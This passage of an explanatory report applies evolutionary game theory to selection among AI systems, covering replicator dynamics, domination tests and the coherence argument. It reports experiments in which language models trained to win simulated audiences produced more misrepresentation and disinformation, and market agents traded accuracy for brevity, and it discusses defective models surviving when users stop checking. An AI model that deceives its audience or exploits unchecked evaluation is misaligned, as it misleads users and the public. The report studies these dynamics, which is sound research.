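# Which Undesirable Behaviours Survive Selection among AI Systems

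## Populations, payoffs and dominated strategies

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which different behaviours compete and the more successful ones spread. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain conflicts between animals, and economists took it up in the late 1980s. Classical game theory starts from a rational individual choosing among options, whereas evolutionary game theory, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, starts from a population whose members each follow a set behaviour. The theory studies a feedback loop in which a behaviour's success depends on what everyone else is doing and changes how common that behaviour is, which in turn changes how successful every behaviour is.

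AI systems form populations of this sort. Developers train many candidate versions of a model and keep a few. Firms try several agents and keep paying for the ones that perform, and training algorithms reinforce some ways of answering at the expense of others. Some of the behaviours in these populations are unwelcome. Mathematicians have exact results on when competition alone eliminates a behaviour, at least if that behaviour always earns a lower payoff than some alternative.

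### Variants, shares and payoffs

A *variant*, which game theorists call a strategy, is one of the competing versions of a model, an agent or a behaviour. Its *share* is the fraction of the population it makes up, so the shares add up to one. The state of the population is the full list of shares at a given moment. A *chooser* is the user, firm, developer or training algorithm that moves share from one variant to another.

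A variant's *selection payoff* is whatever determines how much choosers keep, copy or reinforce it. This might be revenue in a market or ratings on a leaderboard, and in training it is reward. The selection payoff does not necessarily match what is good for people.

The running example in this report is an assistant with two versions. The "plain" version answers the question and stops, while the "padded" version gives the same answer surrounded by needless text. Suppose that each version starts as half of the population, and that plain has a selection payoff of 1.0 and padded has 0.8, whatever the mix of the two. Whether padding actually has a lower payoff than brevity is an empirical question, and the mathematics works the same way with the labels swapped.

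### Strict and weak domination

One variant *strictly dominates* another if it earns more in every state of the population. Plain strictly dominates padded:

| Selection payoff | 90% plain, 10% padded | Half and half | 10% plain, 90% padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The gap of 0.2 is the *domination margin*. Plain can strictly dominate padded even if payoffs vary. Suppose crowding lowered plain's payoff to 0.6 and padded's to 0.4 in some states. Padded would then earn more without crowding (0.8) than plain would with it (0.6), but plain would still strictly dominate padded because strict dominance compares the two variants under the same conditions.

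A fixed blend of variants can also strictly dominate another variant. For example, a coding model might earn 1.0 from programmers and nothing from novelists, a prose model the reverse, and a generalist 0.4 from both. Neither specialist beats the generalist with every clientele, but a half-and-half blend of the specialists earns 0.5 with any clientele, so it strictly dominates the generalist. Viossat (2011) uses a game of this shape in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* to show that some kinds of selection fail to remove a variant like the generalist.

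*Weak* domination is a looser relation. In the definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), one strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and strictly better in at least one. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, illustrates it with a monopolist who must decide how to treat a competitor that might enter the market. The monopolist's payoffs are:

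| Monopolist's payoff | Competitor enters | Competitor stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 4 |
| Fight | 0 | 4 |

Fighting lowers the monopolist's payoff only when a competitor enters the market. If competitors stop trying to enter, the two policies have the same payoff, so selection favours neither. Similarly, a model that mishandles some rare kind of request gets the same payoff as a sound model until such a request arrives.

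Being dominated is different from being undesirable, though the two are easy to confuse because the padded assistant is both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game of cooperation and betrayal, a defector earns more than a cooperator against any opponent, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Yet a population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors. Weibull points out that if almost everyone starts by cooperating and the better-paid strategy spreads, players gradually switch to defecting and the average payoff falls. Selection then leaves everyone worse off by removing cooperation, the dominated behaviour.

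### The replicator equation

Forecasting from payoffs requires a rule for how population shares change. The oldest and best-studied rule in the field, the replicator dynamic, comes from biology. *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2005) traces its game-theoretic form to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker, and its name to Schuster and Sigmund, who borrowed "replicator" from Richard Dawkins.

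Suppose that the number of copies of each variant grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff. Plain copies then multiply at a rate of 1.0 per unit of time and padded copies at 0.8. Both are growing in absolute numbers. But the total number of copies grows at the average payoff, meaning each variant's payoff weighted by its share, and padded grows more slowly than the total. A share is a variant's number of copies divided by the total, and the percentage growth rate of a quotient is the rate of the top minus the rate of the bottom. So the percentage growth rate of a share is the variant's payoff minus the average. Write xᵢ for the share of variant i, Fᵢ for its payoff and A for the average payoff. Then

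dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ − A)

This is the replicator equation. At the start of the example, the average payoff is 0.9, so padded's share shrinks at a rate of 10% of itself per unit of time, or five percentage points of the whole population. Later, when nearly everyone uses plain, the average is close to 1.0 and padded's share shrinks at close to 20% of itself per unit. The percentage decline gets steeper because the average payoff rises towards plain's as padded gets rarer.

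A variant with a share of zero stays at zero because the right-hand side of the equation multiplies by the share; nobody reinvents a lost variant under this rule. A positive share never reaches zero in finite time, so Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*, define extinction as a share that tends to zero over time. A variant *survives* if its share does not tend to zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding the same amount to every payoff does not change how the shares evolve, so payoffs of 5.0 and 4.8 would produce the same path as 1.0 and 0.8.

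The equation treats shares as changing smoothly, without randomness. Sandholm explains that even when individual choices are random, a large enough population stays close to the smooth path with high probability over any fixed stretch of time, but the approximation breaks down over unlimited time.

### The log-ratio identity

The percentage growth rate of a quantity is the rate of change of its logarithm. So for any variant with a positive share, the replicator equation can take the form

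d/dt ln xᵢ = Fᵢ − A

Now write the same line for a second variant, j, and subtract it from the first. The average payoff appears in both and cancels:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = Fᵢ − Fⱼ

The logarithm of the ratio of two variants' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. No other variant enters the formula, so if a hundred more assistants joined the population, some better than plain and some worse than padded, the ratio of padded to plain would keep falling at the same speed.

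In the example the difference is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The two shares start equal, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. After time t,

ln(padded/plain) = −0.2 t

Padded is down to 1% when plain has the other 99%, a ratio of 1 to 99. That happens when 0.2 t = ln 99, which gives t = 4.595/0.2, or about 23 units of time. The whole path looks like this:

| Time | Padded's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
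| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.8% |
| 23 | 1.0% |
| 46 | 0.01% |

The unit of time depends on how one measures payoffs. If they are growth rates per month, the unit is a month, and padded needs nearly two years to fall to 1%. Halving the margin from 0.2 to 0.1 would double that time to 46 months. A behaviour that is certain to die out can therefore persist throughout the period we care about.

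The identity also holds when the payoff gap between two variants changes from day to day. The logarithm of their ratio then changes by the sum of the daily gaps. If the gap never falls below some fixed positive size, the sum grows without limit, which is the core of the theorems on when dominated variants disappear. Under weak domination the gap can shrink to zero, and the sum may then stay bounded, leaving the worse variant with a sizeable share.

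### Why economists expected competition to remove inferior conduct

Economists had a version of this idea well before they had the equations. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, wanted to explain how economics could predict the behaviour of firms when managers, facing an uncertain future, cannot calculate how to maximise profit. Alchian's answer was that only firms that make profits stay in business, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, though no traveller planned the route. In this account, imitation, innovation and profit correspond to heredity, mutation and natural selection in biology.

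Alchian claimed only that survivors had to be better than their actual rivals. As in a race, the prize goes to "the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Milton Friedman went further in 1953. In a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, he argued that firms which happen to behave as profit-maximisers would prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources and could survive only on money from outside. On this view, natural selection justifies economists in assuming that firms maximise profits.

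This is plausible, but it is a claim about a process over time, and whether inferior conduct shrinks towards nothing depends on the payoffs and on how resources move. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected on roughly these grounds that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists ought to model the selection itself and see what it implies. Sidney Winter tried in 1964 to identify when selection would favour maximisers at all, and *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) revisits his critique. Weibull imagines a friend from outside economics asking, more bluntly, why economists who rely on the argument do not prove it.

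Blume and Easley tried to prove Friedman's claim that profit-maximising firms drive out the others, with mixed results. In their first model, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions, maximising firms do drive out the others, but prices shift as firms grow and shrink, and the market can cycle for ever instead of settling into the efficient state that the textbook describes. They then let outside investors supply capital. If investors disagree about which firms are profitable, the ones with mistaken beliefs may grow richer and keep funding firms that do not maximise profits. Friedman had allowed that outside money could support such firms temporarily, but in some of Blume and Easley's examples it does so indefinitely.

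### One pair of payoffs, two outcomes

A *selection dynamic* is a rule that turns payoffs and current shares into changes in shares. Three families are common.

- Under the *replicator dynamic*, each variant's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.
- Under the *best-response dynamic*, choosers who reconsider switch to whichever variant currently earns most.
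- Under an *imitation dynamic*, choosers adopt only variants that they see others using, so an absent variant never appears.

The families overlap because the replicator equation, though it comes from biology, also describes a population of people copying each other. We can see this from a *revision protocol*, the rule that a single chooser follows when reconsidering which variant to use. In one such protocol, the chooser meets one other user at random and adopts that user's variant at a rate equal to its payoff. With the population split evenly, half of all choosers use padded and half of their encounters are with plain users. Plain's payoff is 1.0, so share flows from padded to plain at 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25 per unit of time. Padded's payoff is 0.8, so share flows back at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. Padded therefore loses a net 0.05, the same five percentage points that the replicator equation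 gave.

The next copying rule changes only the first step, and the payoffs stay the same. Instead of meeting one person, the chooser looks at several and is disproportionately likely to notice whatever is unusual among them. Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that a strictly dominated variant can survive under copying rules of this kind, even when the population has only two variants. For choosers who search the available options directly instead of copying, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* (2010) that dominated variants can survive in some games under a broad class of dynamics, though the best-response dynamic always removes them.

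Plain earns 1.0 and padded earns 0.8 in every state of the population, under both copying rules. Padded's share falls to zero when choosers copy from a single random encounter, but padded keeps a lasting share when rare variants attract enough attention.

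## What selection among AI systems rewards

In the example of plain and padded, the payoffs of 1.0 and 0.8 were given. For a real product, somebody has to work them out. Each payoff should measure how much a behaviour helps a variant spread, but it is easy to write down how good the behaviour is instead.

### Three measures of success

Suppose the company selling the assistant bills by the word and its customers rarely look at their invoices. The padded version then brings in more money than the plain one. If the company keeps whichever version earns more, the padded version has the higher selection payoff, even though it still wastes its readers' time. The assistant may also have preferences, at least in the thin sense that it steers towards some outcomes when it can. It might steer towards short answers whenever its instructions leave the length open, but the company would still keep the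 padded version.

So we need to keep the selection payoff apart from two other measures:

- The *value to people* is the good or harm that a variant does to its users and to everyone else.
- The *system's own preferences* are whatever the AI system steers towards, if it steers towards anything.

Selection depends only on the selection payoff. A system's value to people affects the outcome if it changes what choosers do, for instance when irritated readers cancel their subscriptions. The system's own preferences affect the outcome in the same indirect way.

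One can find the selection payoff by asking who chooses among the variants, what they can observe, and how their reaction changes a variant's share. A user who rates an answer a minute after reading it can observe its tone and length but rarely a mistake that surfaces a month later, so the payoff usually omits that mistake. The payoff can also differ between stages of a model's life, in which case each stage needs its own payoff table. For example, a training algorithm may reinforce long answers because graders liked them, and customers may later drop the same model for being wordy.

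Crossing harm with domination gives four cases:

| | Dominated in selection payoff | Not dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Padding, if irritated readers cancel | Padding, if the company bills by the word |
| Harmless or useful | Safety testing, if it only delays the launch | Correct answers, if buyers check them |

Competition may eliminate padding if readers cancel because of it, depending on the selection dynamic. When the company bills by the word, it is a mistake to wait for competition to solve the problem. A variant that is not dominated can still die out, but theorems about dominated variants cannot be used to predict whether it will.

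### A useful behaviour that always loses

Safety testing is in the table because a behaviour that everybody wants can be the dominated one. Take two developers competing for a market worth 10 a year. Each can test its model for safety before release or skip the tests. Testing costs 1 and delays the launch. If both developers make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one of them tests, the other launches first and takes 7, leaving 3. The numbers are invented, and the payoffs to one developer are:

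| Developer's payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Skip | 7 | 5 |

Skipping earns 3 more than testing whatever the rival does, so it strictly dominates testing. The same holds in a large population of developers who meet in pairs like this. If a share x of them test, a tester earns 2 + 2x on average and a skipper earns 5 + 2x, so the gap is 3 for every x. Under the replicator dynamic, the log-ratio identity then implies that the share of developers who test falls from 99% to 1% in about 3 units of time.

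Now suppose that each untested model does 4 units of harm to the public. As testing disappears, harm per developer goes from 0 to 4, while the average developer's payoff rises throughout, from 4 to 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the players themselves are worse off when everyone defects.

The result depends on who pays for the harm. El and Zou (2025) observe in *Moloch's Bargain* that the public typically bears the social harm from AI-written deception and disinformation, while the companies deploying the systems may be held accountable only if found legally liable. If each developer in the example had to pay for its own 4 units of harm, skipping testing would earn 3 or 1, compared with 4 or 2 for testing, so testing would strictly dominate.

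### Twenty agents in two markets

An invented table can show only that such cases are possible. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues built two small markets for language-model agents and reported the results in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026). They wanted to bring evidence to a so far mostly abstract dispute over whether AI systems will evolve in a Darwinian sense.

Each run began with 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each round. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. Agents in one market lost 500 for each wrong answer but paid nothing for text, while those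 in the other paid 1 for each token of output (a word or part of one) and nothing for wrong answers.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. Its replacement ran on a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude also reworded the prompts, following a general instruction to introduce variation. Nobody told the agents or the rewording model how payment worked. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not scheme to survive.

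With fines, an agent's selection payoff averages 100 − 500(1 − p) per round, where p is its probability of answering correctly, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. With token charges, the payoff per round is 100 minus the number of tokens the agent writes. At the start, the average agent lost a little over 200 per round in both markets, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a third condition that had no selection:

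| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The same starting population became careful in the market with fines and nearly useless in the token market. By the last round, the average agent in the market with fines was making 70 per round. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60, but at that rate a new agent lasts 17 rounds, far longer than the wordier agents it replaced. The survivors there were bad at earning money but less bad than their rivals, as in Alchian's remark about the race in which every competitor loafs.

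The evolved prompts are readable, which is rare for a product of selection. Late in the token market, they contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the market with fines, they included instructions to double-check calculations. Selection was much stronger in the token market, where the whole final population descended from a single founding agent in eight of the ten runs.

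### Why the experiment needed a control

A model that rewrites prompts has tendencies that can affect the results. If Claude tends to add "work step by step" to whatever text it receives, agents will become more accurate over the rounds even without selection for accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on cooperation among language-model agents could not rule out this kind of effect. Their own control condition had no payments, and in each round reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents.

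Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise is not statistically significant, but the team could not dismiss it. If it was real, the rewording alone may account for about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. The fall in accuracy to 10% in the token market is better evidence of selection, because accuracy in the control rose. Compared with the control, three of the four changes in the two markets are attributable to selection, and the exception is the rise in token use in the market with fines.

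### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nobody charged or paid for it, because it was correlated with answer length. Across all 1,751 agents the correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was between 0.78 and 0.82 within each of the three conditions, including the one without selection, so it is a property of the model rather than an effect of the markets. With extended thinking switched off, Claude usually needs to write out the steps to get a long multiplication right. Biologists call characteristics that vary together *correlated traits*, and selection on either one shifts both.

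Accuracy did not itself reduce an agent's earnings. An agent that reached the right answer in 50 tokens would have earned exactly as much as one that reached a wrong answer in 50 tokens. But accuracy was correlated with length, so the accurate agents mostly wrote more, and an agent that writes more earns less in this market whatever the other agents do. Domination holds between whole variants, so a useful trait can disappear if the variants that have it also tend to have a trait that lowers earnings.

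The same could happen to the assistant with two versions if a company penalised its models for length to reduce padding. The penalty would also apply to necessary working, and a model that stops showing its steps may get more answers wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues expect this kind of pressure in practice, since most real AI systems operate under some cost or limit on tokens.

Their experiment shows that a market can do this, but gives little indication of how often real markets will. They used one model and one kind of task, and they tuned the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot study. The agents could not talk, trade or set prices. None of the markets penalised both errors and token use, which is a serious gap because most buyers care about both. The token market is closest to a trade in which customers pay by length and nobody verifies the answers.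 Pilgrim and colleagues concede that poor agents are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work, but point out that in some fields checking is impossible or does not happen.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou studied selection during training, where an algorithm makes the choice and changes the model itself. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news stories, each based on a real product description, biography or article.

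For each item, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's favourite and discarded the other, a method called *rejection fine-tuning*. In a second method, *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments. The simulated voters saw only the two messages, with no product description to check them against, so a false claim could lose votes only if it sounded false.

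El and Zou then tested the trained models against the untrained ones on new items. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its source and flag harmful content. GPT-4o's flags agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 sampled messages. The results with text feedback follow, with gains given in percentage points above an even split of wins.

| Content flagged | Qwen's gain | Qwen's messages flagged | Llama's gain | Llama's messages flagged |
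|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

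Flagged content became more common in nine of the ten cases, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the reported figure was 78.

The increases look larger in the paper's abstract than in the table because the abstract gives relative changes. Its most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, along with a gain of 5.9 points.

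Two results do not fit the idea that the audience rewarded falsehood itself. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's social-media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by 29%. Falsehood may be another correlated trait, a by-product of a bolder style that the audience likes. The experiment does not separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of style.

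El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, defined by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, compared with 29% for the first audience, and populist rhetoric rose by 19%, compared with 10%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effects of selection therefore differed between the audiences, even though the same language model simulated both.

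Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing Llama's trained version over the untrained one in 56% of 925 comparisons, close to the gain in simulation. This confirms that the training made pitches more persuasive, for one model in one task. It does not show whether real customers would keep rewarding false claims after the product arrived. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they know things beyond the message in front of them.

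Other training experiments have found weaker effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in a model's behaviour after 50 steps of online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own fresh attempts. That is a short run, so it could have missed a slow effect. In the same work, fine-tuning on outcomes that favoured honesty made the model lie less often. So training on outcomes does not inherently favour deception, just as the arithmetic markets did not inherently favour wrong answers.

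### Losing by one's own standards

Writers on AI safety often call a strategy "dominated" when another would have been better by the system's own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. It holds a slice of mushroom and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple. It then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, which leaves it with its original slice and one cent less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses this example in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, calls this a dominated strategy because the agent's own preferences make keeping the first slice strictly better.

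Such examples are the basis of the *coherence argument*, a forecast about what selection will do to advanced AI. Omohundro (2009) reasons in *AGI-08 Talk* that rivals have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and use them to take its money. Markets therefore push agents towards consistency, and natural selection does the same to species. This process ends with an agent that maximises *expected utility*. Such an agent acts as if it had a number for how much it wants each outcome, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and picked the action with the highest total.

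Omohundro adds that markets and evolution can put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He expects an AI system that can redesign itself to look for every weakness it might have, whether or not competitors are exploiting it, and to repair those that don't take too many resources to fix.

Yudkowsky's version relies less on self-redesign. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that any strong and general optimisation will tend to eliminate behaviour that is visibly worse than an easy alternative, even if nobody is aiming at rationality. A programmer who sees an AI system spend $150 on taxis to end up where it started will fix the problem, and a training algorithm will reinforce the versions that didn't waste the money. He concludes that humans should not expect to predict specific inconsistencies in a highly optimised system.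 He names exceptions, including inconsistencies that don't harm the agent and kinds of optimisation that fail to remove a particular fault.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. Their theorem does not establish that an agent that breaks a rule must follow a dominated strategy, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from it. One of the rules is *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often break this rule. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, and still be unable to rank them after the law firm slightly reduces its offer.

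A person like this could give up the original law offer for music, and then give up music for the reduced law offer, which is worse than what they had at first. They can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they already turned down. Someone who follows this policy breaks the completeness rule but never ends up with a dominated outcome, so selection against dominated strategies would not remove the policy.

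Even agents that could be led through a cycle of losing trades may not lose much. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 5* that humans are inconsistent and fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but usually don't keep losing money to the same trick. An AI system that could limit its losses equally well would be under little pressure to become fully consistent. They think the argument for such pressure is strongest in competitive settings, where somebody is likely to find and exploit the weakness.

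Company boards can have inconsistent preferences and still survive competition. Suppose three directors rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle like the one in the pizza example. Firms with boards that vote survive in fierce markets, presumably because outsiders seldom get the chance to charge them for a series of trades that ends where it began, and because the advantages of voting outweigh the occasional inconsistency. For an AI system, checking every choice against every other also takes computing power that a developer could use to make the system better at its job.

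Even if the forecast came true, consistency alone would not let us predict a system's behaviour. We would also need to know something about what the system wants because, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh note, one can describe any sequence of decisions as maximising some utility function, if the function may be arbitrarily complicated. The agent with the pizza might simply enjoy swapping slices. AI Impacts' *Agency* makes a more modest claim, that there is probably a pressure towards coherence in systems that have preferences.

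The strength of that pressure depends on how much of the loss reaches the selection payoff. Suppose two purchasing agents each earn 1.0 per month for their owners, but one has circular preferences. If traders exploit those preferences every month at a cost of 0.2, the inconsistent agent earns 0.8. Under the replicator dynamic, it falls from half of the population to 1% in 23 months, just as padded did. If traders exploit them in only one month out of a hundred, the average loss is 0.002 per month, and the same decline takes about 190 years. If traders never discover them, the two agents earn the same and selection favours neither.

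A system can also lose under selection without making any mistake by its own preferences. An honest sales assistant, for example, may prefer to describe a product accurately even though it will sell less. No trader can exploit this preference through a cycle of trades. But if a rival exaggerates, sells more in every state of the market and is never penalised for exaggerating, the honest assistant is strictly dominated in selection payoff.

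## Testing whether a behaviour always loses or loses only in rare situations

Once we know what selection rewards, we can test whether a rival dominates a behaviour. The test starts from a table of payoffs, with a row for each variant and a column for each situation. A situation might be a kind of customer, a kind of task or a competitor's move. For the two assistants, the columns could be quick questions and long reports, with the plain assistant earning 1.0 and the padded one 0.8 in both.

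A real market mixes situations, and a variant's payoff there is usually the average of its row, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the plain variant leads by 0.2 in every column, it also leads by 0.2 in every mixture, so we don't need to check mixtures separately. We do need to check them if payoffs don't average this way, for instance if crowding sets in suddenly once a variant passes a certain share.

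The answer depends on which columns the table includes. Suppose some clients judge a report by its thickness, and padded earns 1.1 from them while plain earns 1.0. If the table has a column for a market made up only of these clients, plain no longer dominates padded, because padded wins in that column. But if these clients never exceed 1% of the market, the column should describe a market where they make up 1%. Padded then earns 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.803, which is 0.197 less than plain, so plain dominates again.

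### Comparing a behaviour with blends of its rivals

Comparing a behaviour with a single rival only requires subtracting its value from the rival's in each column. If the rival leads in every column, selection favours it in every state by at least its smallest lead.

A behaviour that passes this comparison may still lose to a blend. There are infinitely many blends, but we can search all of them at once with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a quantity when all the constraints are weighted sums. Write U(s) for the behaviour's payoff in situation s, Uⱼ(s) for the payoff of rival j, and pⱼ for the weight of rival j in the blend. The programme is:

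maximise e, subject to

p₁U₁(s) + … + pₙUₙ(s) − U(s) ≥ e for every situation s,

p₁ + … + pₙ = 1, and every pⱼ ≥ 0.

The result is the largest lead e that any blend can guarantee in all situations. If e is positive, a blend strictly dominates the behaviour. If e is negative, no blend dominates it even weakly. If e is zero, some blend never does worse than the behaviour, and a second programme tests for weak domination by maximising the sum of the gaps while keeping every gap at zero or above. If the maximum sum is positive, the blend weakly dominates the behaviour. If it is zero, the two always earn the same.

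Viossat uses a family of games with the following shape, similar to the earlier example of the coding model, the prose model and the generalist:

| Selection payoff | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 4 | 1 |
| Second specialist | 1 | 4 |
| Generalist | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Each specialist beats the generalist in one situation and loses in the other, so neither dominates it alone. A blend that gives the first specialist a weight of p and the second a weight of 1 − p earns 1 + 3p in situation 1, a lead of 3p − 1.4 over the generalist. It earns 4 − 3p in situation 2, a lead of 1.6 − 3p. Raising p increases the first lead and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which happens at p = 0.5, where both are 0.1. The equal blend therefore strictly dominates the generalist with e = 0.1. The weights must stay close to equal, since a blend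 with 60% of the first specialist earns only 2.2 in situation 2, less than the generalist's 2.4.

In a two-player game, a strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best choice against some mixture of the opponent's moves, a fact used in the textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Weibull, 1995). With payoffs of 2.4, the generalist is never the best choice, because at least one specialist averages 2.5 or more in any mixture of situations. If the generalist earned 2.6 in each situation, it would be the best choice in an even mixture, and the programme would return e = −0.1. Whether selection removes a variant that loses only to a blend of other variants depends on the selection dynamic.

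For a behaviour that always loses to disappear, the rivals in the table also have to be in the population. Weibull points out that a strictly dominated strategy persists if the whole population starts with it. If the columns are competitors' behaviours, the table changes as competitors disappear, so the test is worth repeating without them. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, proved that the replicator dynamic and some related dynamics also eliminate strategies that become strictly dominated only after others have been eliminated.

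### Small margins and noisy measurements

In practice the payoffs are estimates. Suppose observations in each cell have a standard deviation of 1, and we make n observations per cell. In the generalist's case, the margin is the difference between the average of two estimates and a third estimate, so its standard error is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/√n, or about 1.22/√n. For the margin to be twice its standard error, we need 600 observations per cell if the margin is 0.1, and 60,000 if it is 0.01.

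Measurement error can also bias the test in either direction. The margin is the smallest gap across the columns, and the smallest of several noisy numbers tends to be too low. If a rival truly leads by 0.1 in each of ten situations, and each measured gap has an independent error of about 0.1, the smallest measured gap will average about −0.05, and a real case of domination will be missed.

The search for the best blend has the opposite bias, because the best of many noisy candidates tends to look better than it is. If ten rivals earn exactly as much as the behaviour in a single situation, with the same measurement error, the one with the highest measured earnings will appear to lead by about 0.15 on average. One precaution is to choose the blend using half of the data and measure its lead on the other half.

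### Bad traits bundled with good ones

Choosers adopt or drop whole models, so the rows of the table have to be whole models too. Suppose that padding lowers a model's payoff by 0.2 and that strong coding skills raise it by 0.5:

| Model | Selection payoff in every situation |
|---|---|
| A: plain, weak at coding | 1.0 |
| B: padded, strong at coding | 1.3 |
| C: plain, strong at coding | 1.5 |

If only A and B are on sale, B strictly dominates A. Under the replicator dynamic, B grows from half of the market to 99% in about 15 units of time, and padding spreads with it. An experiment that removed the padding from B would correctly find that padding lowers its payoff by 0.2, but choosers cannot pick a version without padding until a developer makes one. C strictly dominates B once a developer releases it. Starting from 1% of the market, C then needs about 46 units of time to push B down to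 1%.

This is the reverse of the correlated-traits effect in the token market, because selection spreads a bad trait instead of removing a good one. One line in a system prompt may be enough to stop a model padding its output, but a fault that emerged from the same training run as a valuable skill may be much harder to separate from that skill. Until somebody separates them, the faulty model may have no rival that dominates it.

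### A defect that matters only when somebody checks

With weak domination, the programme returns e = 0, and the forecast depends on how often the situations that expose the behaviour occur. Suppose that a model has a defect that users discover only if they check its work:

| Model's selection payoff | User checks | User trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 |
| Defective | 0 | 1 |

At first, half of the models are defective, and the share of users who check, c, is 20%. Checking takes time, and the harm from the defect falls on other people, so a user who checks always earns 0.1 less than one who trusts. Both populations follow the replicator dynamic.

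1. The average user earns 0.1c less than a user who trusts. The share of trusting users, 1 − c, therefore grows at a percentage rate of 0.1c, and checking dies out.
2. A defective model loses 1 whenever a user checks, so on average it earns c less than a sound one. By the log-ratio identity, ln(defective/sound) falls at a rate of c.
3. That rate is ten times the growth rate of trust. So whenever the logarithm of the trusting share rises by some amount, the log-ratio of defective to sound models falls by ten times as much.
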